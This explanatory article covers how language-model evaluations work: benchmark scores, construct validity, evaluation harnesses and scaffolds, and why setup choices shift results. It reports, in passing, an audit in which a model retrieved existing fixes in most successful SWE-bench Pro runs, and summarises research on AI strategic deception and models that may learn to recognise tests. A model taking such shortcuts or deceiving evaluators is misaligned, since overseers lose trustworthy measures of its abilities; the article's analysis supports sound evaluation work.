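# Why AI Teams Build Their Own Evaluations: Harnesses, Custom Tests and the Limits of Public Benchmarks

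## What does a score on a language-model test stand for?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers, buyers and researchers compare models largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed, named sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually a percentage, such as 92% on a set of mathematics problems. Hundreds of benchmarks are free to use, but many teams that build products on language models, or study them, also write their own tests, partly because of how these scores are produced.

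### From one question to a score

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of 8,500 grade-school math problems that human writers composed for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. About 1,000 of the problems form the test, and the rest are for training. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. The largest models of 2021 struggled with the set. Leading models now solve nearly all of it, so it no longer distinguishes between them, but it is still a good example because its parts are easy to see.

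Test makers start with an ability they want to measure, such as mathematical reasoning over several steps. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so they choose a task that should bring it out, such as answering short word problems. A single question or task is called an item. In one GSM8K item, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person gets. The four batches make 96 cookies, so each person gets 6.

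The model then writes an output, normally a few lines of working followed by an answer. The form of the output affects the result. When Cobbe and colleagues trained one of their smaller models to give only the final answer, the share of problems it solved dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Next, a grader decides whether the output passes. The grader can be a text comparison, a suite of software tests, a person, or a second language model, called a model judge. The usual grader for GSM8K is exact match, which compares the model's final answer with the stored one, so 6 passes and 7 fails. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, used exact match for GSM8K. The software first has to find the answer in the model's text, and the method for finding it can change the result. Exact match does not check the working, so a solution can pass despite faulty reasoning, as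 some did when Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by their final answers alone.

The last step is an average. If *s*ᵢ is 1 when the model passes item *i* and 0 when it fails, the score on *n* items is

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

A model that passes 920 of 1,000 items scores 92%. Since a model can answer the same question differently each time, evaluators often run several attempts, called trials, per item and average over those as well. The average doesn't show which items a model failed, so two models that score 92% may have failed entirely different problems. It also gives a two-step sum the same weight as an eight-step one.

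The 92% describes only how the model did on one set of problems, with one set of instructions and one grading rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers, points out that the items in any benchmark are a sample from a much larger set that could have served the same purpose. The statement "this model reasons well about mathematics" is an inference from the score, and it can be wrong.

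Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers tend to report benchmark results as if these were the capabilities themselves. Kearns argues that users and policymakers have little interest in any particular mathematics benchmark and want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file taxes or price insurance. Keller, Steed and Bergman of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, describe the same mismatch between claims about "mathematical reasoning" and tests that measure accuracy at answering mathematics problems.

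Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels of measurement. The background concept is the loose idea people have in mind, such as mathematical reasoning. The systematized concept is an explicit definition of that idea, such as "solving word problems that need two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic". The measurement instrument is the test problems together with exact match, in this case, and the individual measurements are results such as the 1 that a model earns for Beth's cookies. Wallach and colleagues argue that people in machine learning appear to skip the systematized concept and go straight from the loose idea to the instrument. Two groups can then both report on mathematical reasoning when one has tested sums and the other proofs, with no written definition to reveal the difference.

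### Evals, harnesses and scaffolds

People who test models usually call an evaluation an "eval". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an eval in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* as a test that gives a system an input and applies grading logic to its output. Benchmarks fit this definition, and so do custom evaluations, which teams build for their own use cases or research questions. A custom evaluation has the same parts as GSM8K, but the team chooses the items and the grader to suit its own decision or claim.

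An evaluation harness is the software that presents the items to a model, collects the outputs, grades them and computes the score. A scaffold is separate software that lets a model act as an agent, a system that works through a job in many steps by searching, editing files or running commands. The scaffold gives the model instructions and tools and runs the loop in which the model uses them.

People use "harness" both for the software that turns a model into an agent and for the software that tests it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models and datasets, says many of these terms have no universally accepted definition. Makers of coding agents often use "harness" for everything around the model. Other engineers divide that software in two, using "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions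 and "harness" for the loop that runs them. Keeping "scaffold" for whatever turns a model into an agent, and "evaluation harness" for whatever tests it, avoids most of the confusion.

A score on an agent test reflects the model and the scaffold working together, as Anthropic notes, so it should not be attributed to the model alone. Agents also need to be graded differently. If a flight-booking agent writes that it has booked a flight, the grader should check the airline's database for the reservation instead of relying on that message.

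### Construct validity

Psychologists dealt with the gap between a score and an ability long before language models existed. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Its main innovation was the term construct validity, and two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, later explained it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, that people cannot observe directly but assume is reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait its users think it measures.

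Their worked example shows what the idea requires. Suppose that scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Someone who only wants to forecast sweating needs just that figure and the conditions of the study. Now suppose someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety. It might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at bad news. To choose between the two explanations, the investigator has to look for results that they predict differently. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, and show almost no relation to social class or career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. The support for the anxiety claim comes from a pattern of results that the theory of anxiety predicts and the rival theory does not, rather than from any single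 correlation.

Three narrower kinds of validity come up often in work on language models. Content validity is how well the items cover all the important parts of the ability. GSM8K covers grade-school arithmetic fairly well but mathematics as a whole badly, because its problems need nothing beyond early algebra. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance outside the test. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the setting where people will use the system, in which questions may be incomplete, misspelt or asked in the middle of a long conversation.

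A test can have high predictive validity even if its content looks nothing like the work. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks. The employer does not care whether a worker can handle blocks, only whether the score predicts something that matters on the job.

In modern testing practice, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, so no test is valid in general. Keller and colleagues similarly argue that the validity of an AI evaluation depends on its context and the claims it supports, as well as on the test itself. For example, a high GSM8K score is decent evidence that a model can do a child's arithmetic homework, but weak evidence that it can prepare a tax return.

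### Three uses of a score

People put scores to at least three uses, and evidence that suffices for one may be nearly worthless for another.

The least demanding use of a score is comparing models. The models should be tested with the same items, instructions and grader, and the gap between them should exceed what chance would produce. With 1,000 items and a score of 92%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a measured score) is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. A lead of one point therefore means little without a closer analysis, yet Keller and colleagues complain that many reports leave uncertainty out of model comparisons. Even a secure ranking applies only to the test that produced it until evaluators show separately that it carries over to another test or to real use. The degree to which a score or ranking carries over is called its transfer.

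A ranking is not enough to decide whether to deploy a model. Suppose a bank wants a model to answer customers' questions about fees. Knowing which of five models ranks highest does not help much if all five are too poor to use. The bank needs an estimate of how often the model will answer its own customers' questions correctly, and a baseline, such as the accuracy of the staff who answer them now. It also needs to know how bad the worst answers are. An average can hide inconsistency. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, so its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Predictive and ecological validity matter most for this use. Like the employer with the blocks, the bank does not need a theory of the underlying ability if the forecast is good, but it must check the forecast against results once the model is in use.

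A research claim such as "this training method reduces deception" is the hardest kind to support with a score. The researchers need a definition of deception that excludes honest mistakes. They also need a fair comparison, in which they test the same model with and without the new training under otherwise identical conditions. Suppose they have both, and the share of deceptive answers drops from 20% to 5%. The training may have made the model less deceptive, but it may also have taught the model to recognise this kind of test, or to give vaguer answers that the grader no longer marks as deceptive. As with anxiety and ambition, the researchers need to vary the test until the rival explanations predict different results. Using a hundred times as many items of the same kind would reduce the chance error but wouldn't rule out any of these explanations.

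*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines how far existing research meets such a standard. It covers 19 studies of properties, such as deception, that might make AI systems hard to control. Three of the authors independently rated each study on construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether the findings hold in real deployment), and settled differences by majority vote. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments that included several independent demonstrations, but the verdict was still only "weakly plausible", a label that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The main doubt was about construct validity, because the models may have been reproducing a familiar pattern in response to artificial prompts rather than deceiving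 in pursuit of a goal.

None of the 19 studies achieved high external validity. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve it for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test could itself do harm. The ratings involve judgement, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review is a poor guide to what current systems do. It is more useful for showing how far a striking result can be from a supported claim. Most of the studies tested whether a property is present at all. A claim that some method reduces the property also needs a controlled comparison.

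### When there is no test to borrow

Product teams usually build custom evaluations after they change an agent, users report that it feels worse, and nobody can tell whether the users are right. Anthropic describes teams in this position as "flying blind". The qualities they need to track are often specific to the product. Descript, whose agent helps people edit video, built its tests around whether the agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well. A general benchmark has no items about a particular company's editing software.

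Research teams also face a shortage of suitable tests. A benchmark exists because someone has already asked a question and turned it into test items, so a team with a new question often finds no public test. Where tests do exist, they may be few and their results may conflict. Uuk and colleagues had two studies to assess on autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself without human help, and these pointed in opposite directions. A group that wanted to know whether a new safeguard prevents such copying would have no accepted score to look up. Sometimes a public test uses a definition that doesn't fit the team's question. A benchmark for "honesty", for example, may measure factual accuracy. The team then has to define the concept and build its own test before it can begin its experiment.

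Official guidance supports both using public benchmarks and building custom tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, acknowledges that such evaluations cannot meet every objective, but recommends them as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. A second draft followed in August. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Using a public score takes little work, while building a test takes more and may go wrong, so the practical question for a team is when a public score is enough.

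## How does an evaluation harness turn a model's output into a score?

A team can use someone else's score only if it knows how they obtained it, because minor implementation details often decide how well a model scores. Many papers provide neither the code nor enough description for others to repeat the test. *Evaluating LLMs*, a short statement from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds open language models, gives this problem as the reason the group wrote its Language Model Evaluation Harness. The harness runs every model on the same inputs with the same code, and researchers have used it continuously since 2021.

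*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes what the harness's developers learned in its first three years. They often struggled to reproduce published results. Printed prompts (the text given to the model) helped only partly, because authors tidy them up for human readers. Many papers also described their method by citing an earlier paper, and these citations often led back to the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. That paper describes most of its set-up, but it came without code and doesn't include the adjustments that later became common practice.

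Before the harness existed, researchers who wanted to run many benchmarks had to rewrite each one or install and debug dozens of small programs. *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (Gao, Tow and colleagues, 2024), the software's documentation, now lists over 60 standard benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks and variants. Version 0.4.13 came out on 31 August 2026.

### From the task file to the prompt

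A run starts with a task definition. In EleutherAI's harness, this is usually a short text file that specifies the dataset, the part of it to test on, the prompt template, where the correct answer is stored, the metrics to compute and a version number. Biderman and colleagues print such files for ARC, a benchmark of grade-school science questions. They needed to change only two lines to switch from one common way of asking the questions to another.

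The template turns each record into a prompt. Some evaluators introduce a question with "Question:" and others with "Q:", and they label the options "A.", "(A)" or in other ways (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *OLMES*, proposes a standard for these choices. Even a space can matter, because models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and most treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. OLMES therefore puts a space before each option's letter, so that the "B" in the list of options and the "B" in the answer are the same token.

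Many templates also put a few solved items before the real one to show the model what kind of answer to give. Gu and colleagues compared six published sources of scores on the harder part of ARC and found that they used either 25 of these examples or none. OLMES uses five, hand-picked so that the correct answers are spread over the letters, because a model shown four As and one B might learn to favour A.

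A harness needs a default for every such choice. EleutherAI's developers follow whatever the groups that train models agree on. Failing that, they use any clear official implementation, and then whatever evaluators agree on. Biderman and colleagues put trainers first because trainers are harder to persuade and many do not release the models behind their published scores, so anyone who wants comparable figures has to copy their method. The defaults are therefore practical conventions, and a different prompt might well measure the ability better.

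### Requests to the model

The next part is the model interface, which lets a team run the same task on a model stored on its own computers or on one that a company offers over the internet. The interface takes in text and returns either text or a probability.

EleutherAI's harness sends a model three types of request. One gets the probability of a given answer, another has the model write its own answer, and the third measures how well the model predicts a long stretch of ordinary text. The usual measure for the third type is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, where lower is better. Because models divide text into tokens differently, the harness also reports measures per word and per byte (the unit computers use to store text, one per plain English letter).

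### Scoring an option by its probability

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability for every token that could come next. The harness can therefore calculate how probable any answer is without having the model write it. For an answer *y* made up of *m* tokens, following a prompt *x*, it adds up the logarithms:

log P(*y* | *x*) = log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

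The harness computes the log-probability the model assigns to each answer option and counts the option with the highest value as the model's choice. A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable answer.

A harness can present the answer options in two ways. Gu and colleagues use the example of a question asking whether basalt, iron, magma or quartz makes up most of the Earth's core. In the letter format, the prompt lists all four options, labelled A to D, and the harness compares the probabilities of the letters. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness compares the probabilities of the four words themselves. OpenAI's researchers introduced the cloze format because GPT-3 did much better with it, and it still suits small models that cannot handle lettered options. It doesn't work for an option such as "none of the above",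 because the prompt doesn't include the other options. The letter format also takes less compute, because one pass through the model gives the probabilities of all four letters, while the cloze format can take one pass per option.

The cloze format also tends to make long answers look improbable, even when they are right, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Suppose the question is what steam turns into on a cool window. Option A, "ice", has 3 bytes and a log-probability of −4.5. Option B, "liquid water", has 12 bytes and a log-probability of −6.0. Using these raw figures, the harness records A, which is about four and a half times as probable as B. Dividing the same log-probabilities by length in bytes gives −4.5 / 3 = −1.5 for A and −6.0 / 12 = −0.5 for B, so the harness records B and marks the item correct.

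In a blog post, EleutherAI describes the raw and per-byte rules and two others. One divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. The other subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the question, to measure how much the question raises the answer's probability. To apply all four rules to the example, suppose that "ice" is one token and "liquid water" is two, and that their log-probabilities without the question are −5.0 and −9.0.

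| Rule | "ice" | "liquid water" | Recorded choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | −4.5 | −6.0 | ice |
| Per token | −4.5 | −3.0 | liquid water |
| Per byte | −1.5 | −0.5 | liquid water |
| Gain over no question | +0.5 | +3.0 | liquid water |

EleutherAI's harness reports the raw result as "acc" and the per-byte result as "acc_norm". The blog post rejects the per-token rule because two models that assign the same probability to each answer could still get different scores if they divide the text into tokens differently. The last rule needs an extra request to the model.

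No single rule gives the highest score on every benchmark. Gu and colleagues tried all four on 15 models, dividing by characters where EleutherAI divides by bytes. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, the per-character rule gave every model its highest score. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the highest score always came from subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question. OLMES therefore fixes one rule for each benchmark. The rule that gives the highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate, but fixing one at least stops evaluators from picking whichever rule makes their own model look best.

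### Scoring an answer that the model writes

The alternative is to let the model write a reply and then look for the answer in it. The evaluator has to set how randomly the model chooses words and where the reply should stop. The harness then searches the reply, usually for a text pattern such as "Answer:" followed by a letter, and checks whether what it finds exactly matches the correct answer.

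Extracting the answer from a model's reply can go badly wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which random guessing would score 25%. One older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes this to replies that did not follow the required format, which get no points even if the answer is correct. A looser matching pattern would recover some of those answers, but it could also pick up a letter that the model mentioned and then rejected. Biderman and colleagues point out that readers who have neither the extraction code nor the replies can hardly tell a model that doesn't know the answer from one that wrote it in the wrong format.

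Open questions are harder still to score, because people can word the same answer in many ways. Biderman and colleagues call this "the Key Problem" and point out that the best tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple choice avoids the problem by limiting what counts as an answer. Otherwise, an evaluator can match text or use a model as a judge. Text matching fails when the stored answer is 2x+3 and the model writes 3+2x, and model judges also make mistakes.

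Scoring by probabilities works even for a model that has not been trained to follow instructions, and it leaves no reply to parse. Scoring written answers is closer to how people use these systems. A model can do well by one method and worse by the other. For many commercial models, the harness can only score written answers, because the APIs for Anthropic's and OpenAI's chat models do not supply the probabilities it needs.

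Probability scoring is harder to use with models that reason at length before they answer, because a harness that reads the probabilities straight after the question does so before the model has reasoned. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) report in the May 2026 release notes for *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* that the harness no longer allows a model's thinking mode to be combined with probability-scored tasks. Earlier versions accepted the combination and failed without a warning. For written answers in thinking mode, the user must now specify the marker that ends the reasoning, so that the harness can separate the reasoning from the answer.

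### From graded items to a stored result

The metric scores each response 1 or 0, and the aggregation step combines these scores. Even a plain average can be calculated in more than one way. The overall score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, was originally the average over all questions pooled together, but evaluators can also score each subject separately and average those scores. Suppose a model gets 90% on a subject with 100 questions and 50% on one with 900. Pooling the questions gives 54%, while averaging the two subject scores gives 70%.

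EleutherAI's harness also reports a standard error by default, which indicates how much the score might change with other questions of the same kind. The harness estimates it by bootstrapping. It draws many new sets of items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and records how much the score varies across them. The standard error does not cover variation between trials of the same item, which has to be measured with repeated runs.

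The last part is the log. EleutherAI's harness can save every response with its score, so that other people can recompute the results, try a different grader or look for errors without paying to run the model again. Saved outputs also remain available after a model is withdrawn. OpenAI withdrew the widely used model code-davinci-002 in January 2024, and Biderman and colleagues estimate that this made at least hundreds of studies impossible to reproduce. Epoch AI publishes logs for most of the benchmarks it runs, but puts them behind a test that blocks automated visitors, to keep the questions out of future training data.

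These steps are becoming easier to configure. A preview of the next major version of the *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, released in May 2026, combines extraction, scoring and aggregation in one named component. It also lets users switch a benchmark to the cloze format by adding one word to the command.

### What changes for agents

An agent takes actions as well as answering questions, so the harness has to give it an environment to act in. *Inspect*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, handles both question sets and agents and comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. An Inspect task consists of a dataset of items, a solver that produces a response to each item, and a scorer that grades the response. The solver just sends the question to the model in a simple benchmark, but in an agent test it contains the scaffold, which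 can be one of Inspect's own or an existing product such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

One of Inspect's examples is a "capture the flag" exercise, a security puzzle in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text on a computer. The harness creates an isolated environment, called a sandbox, for each puzzle and copies the necessary files into it. The model then repeatedly reasons about what to do, runs a command or Python code, and reads the result. In this example the agent may submit up to three answers, and the run stops after 30 messages. Users can also limit tokens, time and cost.

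These settings affect what the score means. A success rate from runs that allow three submissions is not comparable with one from runs that allow a single submission, and an agent that runs out of messages may have been close to a solution.

The sandbox protects the evaluator's systems from code that nobody has checked. The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes three kinds of isolation: restrictions on the model's tools, barriers that stop it from escaping into or damaging the host computer, and control over its network access. A fresh sandbox also lets each trial begin from the same state.

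When the agent finishes, Inspect passes the final state of the task to the scorer. For the puzzle, the scorer only has to match the text of the submitted answer, because an agent that has not seen the flag before can hardly produce it without solving the puzzle. For other tasks, like the flight booking, the scorer has to check what the agent changed. If the task was to repair a program, the scorer should run tests on the repaired files. Inspect's scorers can also use a model as a judge. Unless the user names a different judge, the standard model-based scorer has the model under test grade its own answers, so a team should check that setting before trusting the result.

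### Consistent scores and suitable items

A harness gives each model the same items and applies the same scoring rules, and if logging is on, it keeps a record that others can inspect. But its code can contain errors. Sutawika and colleagues list many corrections in the May 2026 release. The harness had corrupted some GPQA answers that contained brackets, dropped the question text from prompts in the RACE reading test, and reported an arbitrary value instead of computing a median. These errors applied to every model run on the faulty version, so the comparison could look fair even though the test was broken. Teams therefore need to report which version they used. Biderman and colleagues also advise reading a small batch of outputs before a full run, which can reveal a missing question in minutes.

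Biderman and colleagues, who developed EleutherAI's harness, deliberately leave the choice of test items to the user. They write that they designed the software to make measurements consistent across runs and models, regardless of whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure (its construct validity). They prefer some benchmarks to others, but want researchers to be able to run any of them. The harness can make a GSM8K score reproducible, but it can't make the score relevant to a bank's questions about fees.

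## Why can one model get different scores on the same benchmark?

Developers, universities and leaderboards often score the same benchmark with different software, which can give the same model different scores. In 2023 this led to a public dispute over MMLU, the 57-subject multiple-choice test. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of freely available models, than in Meta's paper.

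Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the scoring code. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the code of the Berkeley researchers who created MMLU. Stanford University had a third version in its HELM project. Hugging Face ran eight models through all three, including these five:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
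|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B scored almost 15 points lower on EleutherAI's harness than on the other two. Falcon-40B ranked first on EleutherAI's harness but third on the others.

All three versions asked the same questions, with small differences in the prompt. EleutherAI's harness left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices:" before the options. The versions differed more in how they scored answers. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model produce an answer, so a model got no credit if its most probable next word was not a letter. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and its text,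 so the wording of an option could outweigh the probability of its letter. The weakest models scored higher under this method. Their scores under the other two were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they may not yet have been able to use lettered options.

The harness may also have had a bug. In Hugging Face's *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, the discussion thread about the complaint, a user wrote that the leaderboard's version of the harness had a tokenization fault, and that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average. EleutherAI's contributors rewrote their MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard. Fixing one leaderboard didn't settle how developers should report MMLU scores. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still criticized developers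 for using non-standard prompts, and gave Google's announcement of its Gemini Ultra model as an example.

### Prompts and sampling settings

Epoch AI has since examined the whole evaluation process, from the prompt to the company that hosts the model, for choices that change a score. It compared the default settings that four popular evaluation libraries use for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Each library had its own prompt, and the libraries also differed in temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, the model should always choose the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen.

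| Library | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Answer format it asks for | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | Yes | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | "Answer:" and a letter on the last line | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | No | The letter of the option | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | No | "Answer:" and a letter on the last line | 0.5 |

These differences mattered little for a recent reasoning model. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, its average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so six points is about 12 questions, and repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much. The test is too small to rule out a real effect of two or three points, but the results show no sign of anything like the 15-point gap on MMLU. Prompts used to affect scores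 on simple benchmarks more, and they still have a larger effect on tests of agents.

### The scaffold

In an agent test, the prompt is part of the scaffold, which also determines how much the model can see of its earlier work. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, can change the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice an evaluator makes in setting up a benchmark, especially for weaker models.

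Much larger gaps appeared in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The agent's score depends on whether it finishes and on how many actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the scaffold, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public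 set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found an even larger effect. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives September results for OpenAI's next model under two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The "Standard" harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The "Provider Adapter" preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

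| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the adapter and effort set to "none" than with the standard scaffold and maximum effort. A high-effort run with the adapter cost about $19,000 instead of $41,000, presumably because the model no longer had to repeat its work.

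OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. That headline overstates the harness's role, because GPT-5.6 Sol had similar settings in July and reached only 38.3% on the public games. A score near 100% required both a stronger model and a harness that let it remember.

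GPT-6.2 Astra showed the same pattern in November. ARC Prize lists it at 100%, a result that depended on the adapted set-up. It scored 70.3% on the standard scaffold, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The September and November models are practically tied at the top of the scale with the adapter but almost eight points apart on the standard scaffold, so the choice of scaffold also affects whether the benchmark can still show a difference between two models.

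Readers can easily mistake a change of scaffold for progress. ARC Prize's results table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in the same column, without noting the scaffold. On the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement in two months, but it leaves much more of the test unsolved than the 99.95% score suggests.

### The computing environment

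Setting up hundreds of separate environments for agents is also difficult. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. Suppose a model solves 334 of those 477, or 70%. Its score on the full set could range from 66.8%, if it failed all 23 missing problems, to 71.4%, if it solved them all.

Scores also depend on how much memory and processing power each task gets. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a February 2026 experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark on which agents write programs, install software and run tests. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark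 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

The engineers then ran one Claude model on the same tasks with the same scaffold under six resource limits, from the strict maximum to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by six percentage points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, errors became much rarer but the score hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than errors fell, because the agents were now succeeding with methods that the tighter limits had ruled out.

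In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model to data. Some agents start by installing many standard data-science packages, which works if there is plenty of memory. Under a tight memory limit, the installation uses up the memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A strict limit therefore favours agents that use little memory, and a generous one favours agents that make good use of heavy tools. Both are reasonable things to test, but readers can't tell from a single score which one the evaluator tested.

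The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, Anthropic found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The engineers saw scores move in the same direction in several Claude models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. They advise benchmark makers to specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system stops the task. They also suggest doubting any lead of less than three points on an agent leaderboard until the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

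An environment can also let a model look up the answers. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark of software problems. It found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out in 63% of the model's successful runs. When Cursor's engineers sealed off the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the gap between the two grew from about 12 points to 19. These restrictions don't fix faults in the tasks themselves. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

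### The connection to the model

Most evaluators reach a model over the internet through an API, a programming interface that the developer or another company provides. The same model can have more than one API, and its score can depend on which one the evaluator uses. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that its newer Responses interface raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3% compared with the older Chat Completions format, which much of the industry has copied. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-percentage-point difference between its own interface and the Chat Completions format on tau-bench, where the model deals with a customer played by a second model. If the older format loses the model's reasoning between turns, this gap may have the same cause as the one on ARC-AGI-3.

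Independent evaluators tend to prefer a common format because it lets them test many models with the same code. Epoch AI says it uses the Chat Completions interface for its standard runs of OpenAI models, so its scores for those models could be somewhat low on tests with many steps.

For open models there is another choice, because many companies host the same one. To measure the effect, Epoch AI ran several popular open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model. The faults included the following:

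- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived in a short time.
- Some sent back empty answers, or answers that broke off before reaching the length limit.
- Some had a lower length limit than they advertised. Others had limits too low for the test, since the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA Diamond properly.
- Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning setting from OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests on to providers, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of effort.
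- A few answers took longer than the ten-minute limit, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

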